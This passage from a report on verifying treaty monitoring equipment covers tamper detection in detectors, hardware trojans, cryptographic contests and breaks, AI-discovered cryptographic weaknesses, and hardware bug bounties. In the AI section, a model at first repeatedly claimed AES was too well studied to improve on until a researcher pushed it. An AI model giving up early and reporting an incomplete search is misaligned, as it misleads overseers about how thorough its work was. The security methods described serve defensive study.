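where p and p′ are the old and new counts at a given energy, and the sum runs over all J energy channels. If only chance separates the two spectra, the result should be about 1. A much larger value means that something has changed.

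The team tried this on a sodium iodide detector with a small caesium source, taking 100 measurements of 30 seconds each. It caught two kinds of tampering:

- **Triggered by the clock.** The altered software added 10% to the counts between 2 and 3 p.m., the time of the planned inspection. A host could use it to remove a tenth of the material from a weapon unnoticed. The inspector's random settings included false clock times between 1 and 4 p.m., so about a third fell in the window. In the tampered system, 38 of the 100 results exceeded the alarm threshold of 2. In the clean one, none did.
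- **Triggered by the count.** The altered software added or removed counts to bring the total close to an expected value. Random settings changed the true total, and the software's corrections then made the spectra look wrong. This time 70 of the 100 results exceeded the threshold, which the team had raised to 4 because the detector drifted more between runs. The clean system produced one clear false alarm, probably from starting up.

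In both cases, the tampering was in a shared software library, so an inspector who checked only the measurement program's own code would have missed it. The method's main attraction is that an inspector can test the whole instrument without knowing where a change might be.

But the method works only if at least one of the random settings activates the trigger. If the trigger covers a fraction f of the possible settings, the probability that 100 tests all miss it is (1 − f)^100. When the inspector picks times from the whole week, the tests will almost certainly find a switch that is active for one day a week, but they will miss one that is active for only ten minutes a week about 90% of the time. An inspector who knows when the inspection will take place can concentrate on those hours, as the team did.

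A more sophisticated switch could respond to something the tests don't vary. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that software which acted only when it detected uranium or plutonium would stay inactive during tests with caesium. Inspectors might then need weapons material for the tests, which would bring back the difficulties with known sources.

Small changes are also hard to detect, so a host with many warheads could take a little material from each. By the formula, the extra χ²/ν from duplicated counts grows roughly with the square of the fraction duplicated. Duplicating 1% of the counts instead of 10% gives about a hundredth of the signal, so each 30-second measurement would have to last about 50 minutes to compensate.

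Fuzz testing may also be of limited use for information barriers, where inspectors need help most. These devices typically output one to six yes-or-no answers, which leaves testers little to compare, and their designers deliberately include few settings that testers could change.

#### Comparing with a trusted copy

The original method needs a baseline recorded before the host had the detector. An inspector who never recorded one, or who later thinks of a new test, has nothing to compare the results with. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) instead compares the suspect detector with a "golden copy", another unit that has stayed in the inspector's laboratory.

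The team used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, one of them dating from 1985 or earlier. Even without tampering, different detectors gave χ²/ν values of about 3 to 15, so the old thresholds of 2 and 4 would have raised constant false alarms. But the values followed a curve when the team plotted them against the pulse width setting. Measurements with active tampering were clearly above the curve, whichever manufacturer's detector served as the reference.

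This is a useful fallback, but the test was easier than the previous one. The tampering duplicated half of the counts instead of a tenth, which should produce a signal roughly 20 times stronger. The normal differences are large enough that a 10% change might not stand out. Li and colleagues also separated the results by eye and did not measure a false-alarm rate. They suggest testing smaller changes, more detectors, and damaged detectors, since ordinary wear could look like tampering.

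In both studies, the people who built the defence also chose the attacks. The results show that the method can work against tampering its inventors thought of. A separate team that knew about fuzz testing would design its switch to evade it.

### Changes inside a chip

A cheater can also put the switch in the hardware with a hardware trojan, a malicious change made to a chip or circuit during design or manufacture. Checking the software will not reveal the trojan, and functional tests may not trigger it.

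An inspector could open the chip and compare it with the design, but some changes are hard to see. Manufacturers make a chip's transistors work by adding small amounts of other elements to the silicon, a process called doping. Changing the doping can leave a transistor permanently on or off without altering the shape of the transistor or the wiring.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes how to weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design by altering the dopants in its transistors. The altered circuit could draw on only 32 bits of real randomness instead of 128, so an attacker who knew about the change would have about four billion possibilities to try, a small number for a computer. The output still passed the chip's self-test and standard tests of randomness. Other researchers showed the following year that an electron microscope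 can reveal such changes with a suitable technique, though an ordinary picture of the wiring would still not show them.

Trojans that add or move components are easier to find. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such changes could be detected on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. After the chips had been manufactured, the red team made small changes to the design files so that the chips no longer matched them. The blue team, which did not know where the changes were, photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to look for mismatches.

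| Chip generation | Blue team's result |
|---|---|
| 90 nm | Found every change |
| 65 nm | Found every change |
| 40 nm | Found every change |
| 28 nm | Missed three changes |

Overall, the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also wrongly flagged about 500 of the more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small building blocks of a chip's logic. The false-alarm rate was about 0.03%, but that still meant more than 13 false alarms for every real change it found. An analyst could reasonably examine a few hundred flagged cells by hand, but the same rate on a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms.

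This is one of the few tests in the field with a real opposing team and a countable result. It supports using older chips in verification equipment, because all three misses were on the newest generation, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The test covered only changes that alter the visible layout, so it provides little evidence about doping. The method also requires the inspector to have a trustworthy design file. If the host put the trojan in the original design, the chip and the file would match.

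## Public contests to break cryptographic standards

A camera or radiation detector that stays in a host's building between inspections can attach a *digital signature* to each reading. Only someone with the instrument's secret key can compute a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check one. A host who wants to change the readings has to extract the key, feed the sensor false input, or break the mathematics of the signature. Small teams test the hardware, mostly out of public view, while cryptographers publish the mathematics and let anyone attack it.

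Public contests rely on attacks because nobody has proved that any widely used signature scheme is hard to break. Designers can often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a particular mathematical problem. But cryptographers believe the problem is hard because many capable people have failed to solve it. That failure is a null result, and publishing the whole design makes it stronger evidence because attackers can spend all their time on the attack. Publication does the defender little harm if the scheme follows the rule set out by the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

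### How a contest works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its first public contest for a cryptographic standard in 1997. It wanted to replace the Data Encryption Standard, a 1970s cipher that many people distrusted because IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA) had kept their reasons for parts of the design secret. Each team had to submit a full specification, working code and an estimate of how much work the best known attack would take. Anyone could then attack the entries. NIST held public conferences, collected comments, eliminated some entries and published its reasons.

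NIST paid no prize money. The winners could expect to see their algorithm in almost every computer, and people who broke an entry got a publication and a reputation. Many attackers had also designed their own entries, which gave them another reason to examine their rivals' work closely. At the first conference, in August 1998, Deutsche Telekom presented a cipher called MAGENTA. Six cryptographers, several from competing teams, worked out an attack during the conference. In the warhead exercises, by contrast, nobody gained anything by beating the system.

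The winner, Rijndael, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Its two designers were Belgian, which made it easier for other countries to accept an American standard. NIST used much the same format to choose SHA-3, a *hash function* that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. It did so again for *post-quantum* schemes, which are meant to withstand attacks by a large quantum computer. Such a machine could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two older families that protect most internet traffic.

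| Contest | From call to first standard | Complete entries | Entries left after each cut | Chosen | Entries with serious published weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997–2001 | 15 | 5 | Rijndael | About a third |
| SHA-3 | 2007–2015 | 51 | 14, 5 | Keccak | About half |
| Post-quantum | 2016–2024 | 69 | 26, 15 | Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon, SPHINCS+, later HQC | About half by the end of 2023 |

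The last column is only roughly comparable across contests. Cryptographers usually call a scheme broken when an attack takes less computation than its designers claimed, even if the attack would still take longer than the age of the universe. The entries counted as broken therefore include some that were never in practical danger and some that were broken using a laptop.

The post-quantum contest best shows how quickly the risk of a break falls over time. According to a count by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, attackers broke 21 of the 69 entries (30%) during the first round, which lasted about a year. Over the next five years, to the end of 2023, they broke another 12 of the 48 survivors, or about 6% a year. Surviving the first year was good evidence of security, but 6% a year is a high rate for systems meant to protect secrets for decades. Bernstein also found that the entries NIST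 had picked for the second round failed more often than first-round survivors as a whole. The most likely reason is that people stopped attacking the entries NIST had dropped, in which case some of those entries are unbroken only because people stopped trying to break them.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Two schemes failed in 2022 after getting much further than the rest. Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures, and SIKE, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key, had just advanced to a fourth round.

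Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the Rainbow signature scheme in 2005. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations, and a forger has to find values that satisfy all of them, which is normally very hard. The signer knows a hidden layered structure that makes this easy. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM in Zurich, published an attack on the smallest version in the second-round submission. It recovered the secret key in 53 hours on average, using an ordinary laptop.

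That version had 64 equations in 96 unknowns. Because of the layered structure, there is a secret family of inputs for which every equation comes out as zero, and finding one member of the family opens up the rest of the key. Beullens's attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point. From it, write down 64 *linear* equations, which are easy to solve.
2. Hope that some member of the secret family satisfies them too. This happens about one time in 16.
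3. Use the linear equations to eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns. This leaves 64 quadratic equations in only 32 unknowns, few enough for known algebraic methods.
4. If there is no solution, pick another starting point.

The break required little new mathematics, yet Rainbow had stood for 17 years. Beullens had published a weaker attack in 2020, which served as a warning. The team could have responded with larger keys, but Rainbow's keys were already large, and its main attraction was efficiency. Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, the simpler 1999 scheme on which Rainbow was based, survived and later entered another NIST contest.

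SIKE failed more suddenly. It developed from a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo in which each party takes a secret walk from one elliptic curve to another and publishes the curve where it ends up. An outsider who sees only the starting and ending curves seems to have no quick way to find the walk. To let the two parties combine their walks, each also publishes where its walk sends certain agreed points. Cryptographers knew that these points might help an attacker, and in 2017 Christophe Petit used them to break some unusual variants, but not SIKE itself.

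NIST advanced SIKE on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted an attack built on a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. The attacker guesses one short stretch of the secret walk and uses the published points to join two curves into a two-dimensional object. A certain map from this object leads to something that splits back into two separate curves if the guess is right, but almost never if it is wrong, so the attacker can check each stretch before going on to the next. Recovering a key on a single processor core took 62 minutes for the smallest standard version and about 21 hours for the largest. Microsoft had been offering $50,000 since 2021 to anyone who broke a much smaller version, and the attack broke that version in minutes.

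SIKE had survived for 11 years when researchers broke it using a 25-year-old theorem. Few of the people who had attacked it knew this part of geometry, so more people with the same training would probably have helped little. In the earlier calculation, this means that a very large number of person-days had given a smaller chance of finding the flaw than anyone assumed.

NIST had standardised neither scheme, so the contest served its purpose. Its success also depended on its length. If NIST had chosen its signature schemes in 2020, Rainbow could have been in use when Beullens broke it.

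### A claimed attack that lasted eight days

Contest organisers also have to deal with claimed attacks that do not work. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum algorithm for certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Kyber and Dilithium, which NIST was about to standardise, rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in such grids. Chen's algorithm did not cover the exact versions of the problems used in those schemes, but if it had been correct, it would have badly shaken confidence in them.

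Specialists began checking the paper line by line. On 18 April Chen announced that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error in the last of the algorithm's nine steps, and that there was no known way to fix it.

A false report of a weakness can do harm, because replacing a standard is expensive and the replacement may be worse. The equivalent in verification is a false accusation against an honest host. Chen's claim was settled in eight days because everyone could see the whole argument, while the American accusation about Lop Nur was still unresolved after ten months because almost nobody could see the evidence.

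NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM (from Kyber) lets two parties agree on a key, while ML-DSA (from Dilithium) and SLH-DSA (from SPHINCS+) produce signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, so in March 2025 NIST selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. A further contest for signatures began in 2023 with 40 complete entries, of which 14 remained by October 2024.

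### When AI joined the attackers

One of those 14, a lattice scheme called HAWK, reached the third round after two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The model's supervisor was not an expert in lattices. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but did not know whether an attacker could find one. For a small version of HAWK, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction of about 67 million times. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore its security, which removes much of its appeal.

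The "two years of expert review" may have involved less work than the phrase suggests, because a small number of specialists had to divide their attention among dozens of entries. Nobody recorded how many person-days they spent on HAWK, so the comparison shows that the model found something the specialists missed, but not how much effort it replaced.

Anthropic also used the model on AES. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to see how close attacks are getting. The first attacks on seven rounds date from 2000. The model made the best seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster, but it still needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, far more data than exists in the world. The full cipher is unaffected. This null result is more useful than a report that nobody broke the cipher, because it shows that attacks are still three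 rounds short after 26 years of work.

At first, the model kept reporting that the AES cipher was too well studied to improve on, and the researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, the record would have misleadingly shown that a leading AI had examined AES and found nothing. Anyone relying on an AI's failure to break a scheme needs to know how thoroughly the AI searched for an attack.

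The model took about a week to find its AES results, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Green (2026) explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* that complete attacks like the one on HAWK are easy to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. No one can test a method this way if it only speeds up a calculation that is still impossible to carry out. Computer-checked proofs help, but a human expert may still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

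Later in the year Anthropic turned to lattices in general. On 16 November it privately sent its findings to several cryptographers, some of whom had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Rumours of a catastrophe spread before anything was public. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, notes that even the appearance of the group's website fed the rumours, because people took a plan for calm communication as proof that something alarming had been found.

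The findings came out on 30 November with CIRG's review, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main one is a quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than in earlier attacks, but starts out so high that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and CIRG treats the failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure.

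How meaningful an AI laboratory's results are depends on how much effort it made, which nobody outside the company can measure. CIRG therefore asked AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much work went into each. Such reports would be a large improvement on current practice. HAWK's failure is one success out of an unknown number of attempts, so nobody can infer from it how many of the remaining schemes would fail if attacked the same way.

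### The findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had reported more serious discoveries, which affected some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately accelerate their move to post-quantum schemes.

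At first it was unclear whether this referred to the lattice papers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) settled the question on 3 December, when its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that there was a separate discovery, which was new and valid and concerned other algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

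On 5 December the companies gave their own account, in a joint statement with OpenAI that Anthropic (2026) published. Together with the agencies' remarks, it leaves the public record like this:

| Question | Public answer on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| Did both find the same ones? | Not disclosed |
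| Where are they? | In the underlying mathematics |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Not disclosed, except that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected |
| What would an attack cost, and does it need a quantum computer? | Not disclosed |
| When did the companies find them? | "In recent months"; they are withholding exact dates |
| Whom did the companies tell first? | The US government, which informed the NCSC through classified channels |

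*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) collects the main guesses outsiders have made to fill the gaps. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted removed that there may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security specialist Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of NIST's own curves, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said the company had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. These accounts agree fairly well about elliptic curves, but they may share sources, and none includes an attack that anyone can check.

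In response, Anthropic and OpenAI quickly brought forward the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. According to Soghoian, NIST said it would soon publish an earlier date for retiring the older algorithms, but the NCSC kept its existing timetable. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a US executive order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The NCSC's timetable has the most important systems switching by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse said that nobody should treat its dates as optional.

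### Years of human effort as evidence

NIST standardised P-256 in 2000, and cryptographers had been studying elliptic curves since 1985. If the reports are right, this is a much more serious failure than Rainbow or SIKE, because the curve had passed decades of scrutiny and was used across the internet. Even if the reports are wrong, the companies' statement shows that human experts had missed cryptographic weaknesses important enough for the NSA to issue an urgent warning.

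Failed attacks become weaker evidence of a scheme's security as new techniques appear, and AI models are a new kind of attacker. If people have failed to break a scheme for twenty-five years, that is good evidence that they will not break it next year with the methods they know. It is weaker evidence that the scheme will withstand a model that can read the whole literature, run for days and combine ideas from fields whose researchers rarely work together. Breaking SIKE required knowledge of an obscure theorem, which a model is likely to have already.

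Human scrutiny still had value. The full AES has survived AI attacks so far, and the lattice standards suffered no practical damage in November. The schemes that people studied hardest may well remain the safest, but years of survival should count for less than before. A better record would also state which models attacked the scheme, for how long, and with what instructions. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing could hardly be better, because so many new schemes are still candidates and candidates are easy to replace.

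The governments' advice also carries a risk, because users are moving from old schemes, at least some of which have a known weakness, to ones with fewer years of testing. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. A *hybrid*, which combines two schemes so that an attacker has to break both, reduces this risk. If each scheme had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 400. CIRG recommends hybrids that rest on different mathematics, since otherwise one idea could break both parts.

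### How much a treaty can borrow

A verification system can use a public standard directly. If an inspector's camera signs its pictures with ML-DSA, every failed attack on ML-DSA is evidence that the signatures are hard to forge, even if the attack had nothing to do with the treaty. This holds only if the designers leave the algorithm unchanged, because those attacks would not have tested a private variant, even one meant as an improvement.

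The rest of the system can't draw on public testing in the same way. A mathematical scheme is the same everywhere, and anyone with a laptop and enough algebra could try to break Rainbow from its published description. An information barrier is a physical object, and the one in the host's building may differ from the one that researchers attacked. Few people are allowed to test one on weapons material, and the host can stop them from publishing what they learn. In Field Test 34's laboratories in 1967, the only attackers were a handful of technicians.

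Attacks on equipment are also harder to confirm. Within days of the SIKE paper, outsiders could run the code and recover keys themselves. Someone who reads that a laboratory opened a seal in 43 seconds has to either trust the laboratory or obtain the same seal and learn the manual skill.

Some practices would still carry over. Governments could publish the unclassified parts of a design and give copies to rival teams, much as Switzerland's postal service opened its voting system to outside attack. They could require designers to state in advance how much effort the best known attack would take, which gives attackers a figure to beat. They could also test deliberately weakened versions. A team might attack a sealed cabinet with one of its three sensors switched off, then with two off. If the attack fails with one sensor off, the inspector knows the complete cabinet has some margin of safety,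 which a single failed attack on the complete cabinet would not show.

Treaty designers may find replacing algorithms the hardest practice to copy from cryptography. Otto reports that the NSA's advice stressed being able to replace an algorithm as much as the algorithm's strength, because equipment bought now may keep the same cryptography for years. A phone can get a new signature scheme overnight, but a sealed detector in a weapons plant can't, because both sides would have to check the new software before trusting it. Designers could reduce the delay by having both sides approve a second scheme at the start and leaving it dormant in the instrument, although the host may object because the dormant code would look a lot like a hidden switch.

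### Attacks that states keep secret

This assumes that people who find an attack publish it. A state's codebreakers usually have good reason not to, so the absence of a published attack may mean either that nobody has found a flaw or that someone is using one.

In 1974, the IBM designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that AES later replaced, discovered differential cryptanalysis. This powerful attack compares how pairs of similar messages change when encrypted. The designers strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. For about 16 years, every other cipher designer in the open world did not know one of the best attacks, so their failure to break a cipher was little evidence that it could resist differential cryptanalysis.

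Soghoian points out that only people with classified access can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses announced in December. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which suggests that Britain did not know, but an agency that did know would have reason to say the same thing. Soghoian adds that the US government's process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws leans towards secrecy and probably does not cover mathematical attacks.

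The earlier formula for null results can account for this if d is the chance that someone both finds the flaw and publishes it. In the earlier example, a d of 90% lowered the chance of a flaw from 50% to 9%. If equally good attackers publish only half of what they find, d is 45% and a null result lowers the chance of a flaw only to 35%.

Withholding a flaw is less effective when independent attackers can also find it. A state can keep its own discovery secret, but it can't stop a university in Belgium from finding the same theorem. In 2026, two companies separately found weaknesses. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography, and the two companies cite Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. By contrast, outsiders can't rediscover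 a flaw in a secret facility or in an instrument that only two governments possess. If one government finds the flaw and stays silent, it may remain for as long as the treaty lasts.

The December findings have moved public cryptography some way towards that situation. The strongest attacks now come from unreleased models that only a few companies can run, and those companies told their own government first. They had good reasons to withhold the details, since publishing an attack before people can defend against it would give it to criminals and foreign intelligence services. But for now the United States may know how to attack an algorithm that other states still rely on. A foreign government negotiating with Washington over a jointly built monitoring instrument would be unwise to accept one of the older signature schemes based on its public record.

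Hybrid signatures are a partial answer, in which each side could choose one scheme and the instrument could sign every reading with both. A host who secretly knew how to break one scheme would still have to break the other to forge a reading. Both sides should still choose schemes that researchers have openly tried to break, because a government may also plant a weakness. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual EC without holding a contest. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could hold a secret key for predicting its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after journalists, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had planted the weakness.

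## Bug bounties and hacking contests against secure hardware

A monitoring instrument needs a processor to compute its signatures, and a host who controls the processor can forge readings without breaking the signature scheme. Manufacturers keep most processor designs secret, so outsiders can't study them as freely as they study a published cipher. Some owners instead use a *bug bounty* to pay outsiders to attack their hardware. Others plant flaws in a design and run a contest to find them.

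A bounty is an open offer of cash from a system's owner for reports of security flaws. The owner publishes a scope, which lists the systems people may attack and the kinds of flaw that count. For example, *Ineligible submissions*, part of the software company GitHub's bounty rules, excludes flaws that require local access to a system. The owner usually promises not to sue or report researchers who follow the rules. It pays the first person to report each flaw, and pays more for severe ones. Many owners rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do. In return, researchers normally agree to keep the flaw secret until the owner has fixed it, and sometimes for longer.

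These terms make a null result hard to interpret. People who find no flaws earn nothing and rarely report what they tried, so the owner may not know how thorough the search was. Paying only for the first report also encourages people to look for easy flaws quickly and give up on hard targets.

A bug bounty shows how many flaws participants found, but not how many they missed. If the organiser of a hacking contest plants flaws in the hardware, they can calculate the share of those flaws that participants found.

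### DARPA's secure processors

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran its first bug bounty from July to October 2020. The bounty, called FETT, tested experimental processors that were meant to stop attacks even when the software running on them had flaws. DARPA (2020) described designs from four teams:

| Design | Team | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| CHERI | University of Cambridge and SRI International | Every reference to memory carries limits on what it can reach |
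| Morpheus | University of Michigan | Encrypts code and memory addresses and keeps changing the keys |
| HARD | Lockheed Martin | Extra circuits watch the main processor for suspicious instructions |
| Sanctum | MIT | Isolated "enclaves" that even the operating system cannot read |

The researchers worked remotely through Amazon's cloud, where reprogrammable hardware emulated the new processors. Each emulated processor ran software with known flaws that it was supposed to make harmless. Most of the researchers already belonged to the network of Synack, a security company. About 500 other people registered for an open qualifying contest, and 24 passed.

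According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the attacks and found ten flaws, seven critical and three of high severity. Most of the critical flaws arose from interactions between the hardware and its firmware or the operating system. In one case, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks*, a researcher stole a password manager from a protected enclave by attacking the software that supervised the enclave.

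DARPA concluded that the bounty had proved the value of the designs. The best evidence is that researchers found most of the reported flaws by writing their own programs to contradict the designers' security claims, which DARPA had also invited them to do. Those flaws did not involve the vulnerable programs the teams had supplied, so the processors seem to have coped well with ordinary software flaws. But DARPA reported no comparison group of researchers attacking the same programs on standard processors, so nobody can say how many attacks the new designs stopped.

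The number of researchers also makes the search sound larger than it was. The 13,000 hours come to about 1,600 person-days of eight hours each. That averages about 230 person-days for each of the seven processors the Michigan team counts, less than the 300 that Sandia's red team might spend on one analysis. A few people probably did most of the useful work. In Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, one participant describes finding four flaws in Sanctum and two in CHERI, which means the other 580 or so researchers found at most four between them.

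#### The processor that nobody broke

*Morpheus II* (Harris, Verma et al.) reports that 535 researchers attacked the Michigan team's processor, making it the second most popular target, and that none of them found a usable flaw. This null result needs several qualifications.

First, the team had simplified the design. DARPA's announcement described a processor that reshuffled its secrets 20 times a second. The version in the bounty changed its keys only when it started up, restarted or detected a security violation. It still encrypted code and the addresses of code, but no longer the addresses of data. The null result therefore applies to Morpheus II and is weaker evidence about the original.

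The scope was also narrow. DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty* invited people to attack the software layer. Attackers of Morpheus II could send requests to a mock medical database, but could not use the ports engineers normally use to inspect a processor. They had the source code and the tools to build their own test programs, but not the exact program running on the target. The designers' adversary model also excluded attackers who physically disturb the chip to cause errors, change how it starts up, or tamper with its random number generator. A host with the processor in its own building could try all of these.

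Harris and colleagues also ran their own tests, trying an attack from each of six common classes. Two succeeded, one by recovering a badly stored password and the other by obtaining information from an error message. Morpheus II was not designed to prevent either attack, so the results did not contradict the claims made for it, but they would still matter to an owner with secrets to protect.

The same paper estimates that, in one kind of guessing attack, finding a single useful fragment of code would take about 57,500 guesses without the processor's protection and about 4 billion with it, roughly 75,000 times as many. This estimate is more informative than knowing that nobody broke in, but it assumes that the attacker has no better method than guessing.

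The rules of the bounty barred the designers from talking to the attackers, so the designers never learned which defences had stopped people. They could only assume it was the encryption. Some of the 535 attackers may have given up after an hour. A treaty body that commissions a similar test should require all participants to keep a log, and should pay them for doing so.

### Contests with planted flaws

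Hack@DAC, a contest held with an annual conference on chip design, began in 2018. Contestants receive the source code of a chip before anyone manufactures it. DAC's 2025 rules require them to find planted flaws, explain the damage each could do, show how to exploit it and suggest a repair.

In *HardFails* (2019), Dessouky, Gens and colleagues describe the first contest, which they organised with Intel engineers. Fifty-four teams took part, seven from industry and the rest from universities. They had two months to look for flaws in a first chip, and the final was an eight-hour session on a more complex one. The organisers based many of the planted flaws on real security failures. One planted flaw made the password check for a debugging port examine only 31 of the password's 32 bits.

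The paper lists 21 planted flaws in the second chip. The teams found ten of them (48%) by inspecting the code and running simulations. According to the text, one team found an eleventh by running test programs. The teams also found ten flaws that the organisers had not planted, some of them in security features. The organisers did not know how many flaws the chip had before they added their own.

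The organisers then tried commercial *formal verification* tools, which check mathematically whether a design can ever break a stated rule. These found nine of the 21 planted flaws:

| Method | Planted flaws found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teams' inspection and simulation | 10 of 21 | 48% |
| Formal tools | 9 of 21 | 43% |
| Either | 16 of 21 | 76% |
| Neither | 5 of 21 | 24% |

The figure for formal tools overstates how well they work, because the people using them already knew where the flaws were and wrote rules to match. Even so, they could not write rules for some of the flaws, and the software ran out of memory on a model of the whole chip. Both methods missed a flaw that left an encryption key in unprotected memory. Detecting it would have required examining the chip's circuits together with the software that configures them.

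These results also allow a rare check of capture-recapture, which estimates the number of undiscovered flaws from the overlap between two searches. Only three planted flaws were on both lists. The corrected formula gives (10 + 1)(9 + 1)/(3 + 1) − 1, or about 27 flaws, but there were 21. The estimate was too high because the two methods were good at finding different flaws. Similar teams tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. A sponsor who uses very different teams will waste less effort on duplicates but should expect to overestimate the number of flaws.

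By the earlier formula for null results, if a system has a 50% chance of containing a flaw like the planted ones, a search with a 48% detection rate that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 34%. A single red team would probably lower it less, because the 48% combines the findings of all the teams. But the final was short, and a chip with so many flaws may be harder to search than a chip with one. Dessouky and colleagues think that several faults in the same password checker helped to hide one another.

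Later contests have used OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, with new flaws added. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues searched it in 2024 and 2025 with five methods, including random testing and a language model (*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, 2026). The model, GPT-4o, looked at one part of the chip at a time and suggested possible flaws. For each one, it wrote a rule that the flaw would break, and conventional tools checked the rule. This approach suits a model that often makes mistakes, since a false suggestion wastes only the time needed to check it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably find more flaws.

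Several methods found the same flaw in the circuit that erases secret keys, but other flaws, such as a faulty range check in a communications port, appear under only one method. The paper presents representative findings and does not compare each method's count with the number of planted flaws, so readers can't tell from it which method was best.

The contests' organisers want to improve chip designers' tools and skills. *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* (Kanuparthi and Khattri, 2025) presents Hack@DAC as part of Intel's effort to encourage research. The contests suit that aim well, but an inspector can learn little from them about whether a finished chip matches its design. The experiment that found 37 of 40 planted changes with an electron microscope did test this. Its detection rate was much higher than the contests', partly because the searchers had a correct design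 to compare with each chip.

### Attacks through the memory bus

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor that can sign statements about the code they run. Cloud companies sell these environments so that customers can process secrets on rented machines. According to the abstract of *TEE.fail*, the newest of the three, makers offer protection even against attackers with full control of a machine. An inspector might hope to use the same signatures to check what a host's computers are doing.

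The processor encrypts data before sending it along the *memory bus*, the wires that connect it to the separate memory chips, so someone who taps the wires should see only meaningless numbers. But to save time, the encryption adds nothing random, so the same data stored in the same place always produces the same encrypted number. By recognising repeats, an attacker can gradually build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings.

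To tap the wires, the researchers plugged a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between the processor and a memory module:

| Attack | Researchers' universities | Memory type | What the board does | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR4 | Records traffic | $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | DDR4 | Redirects traffic | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR5 (newer) | Records traffic | Under $1,000 |

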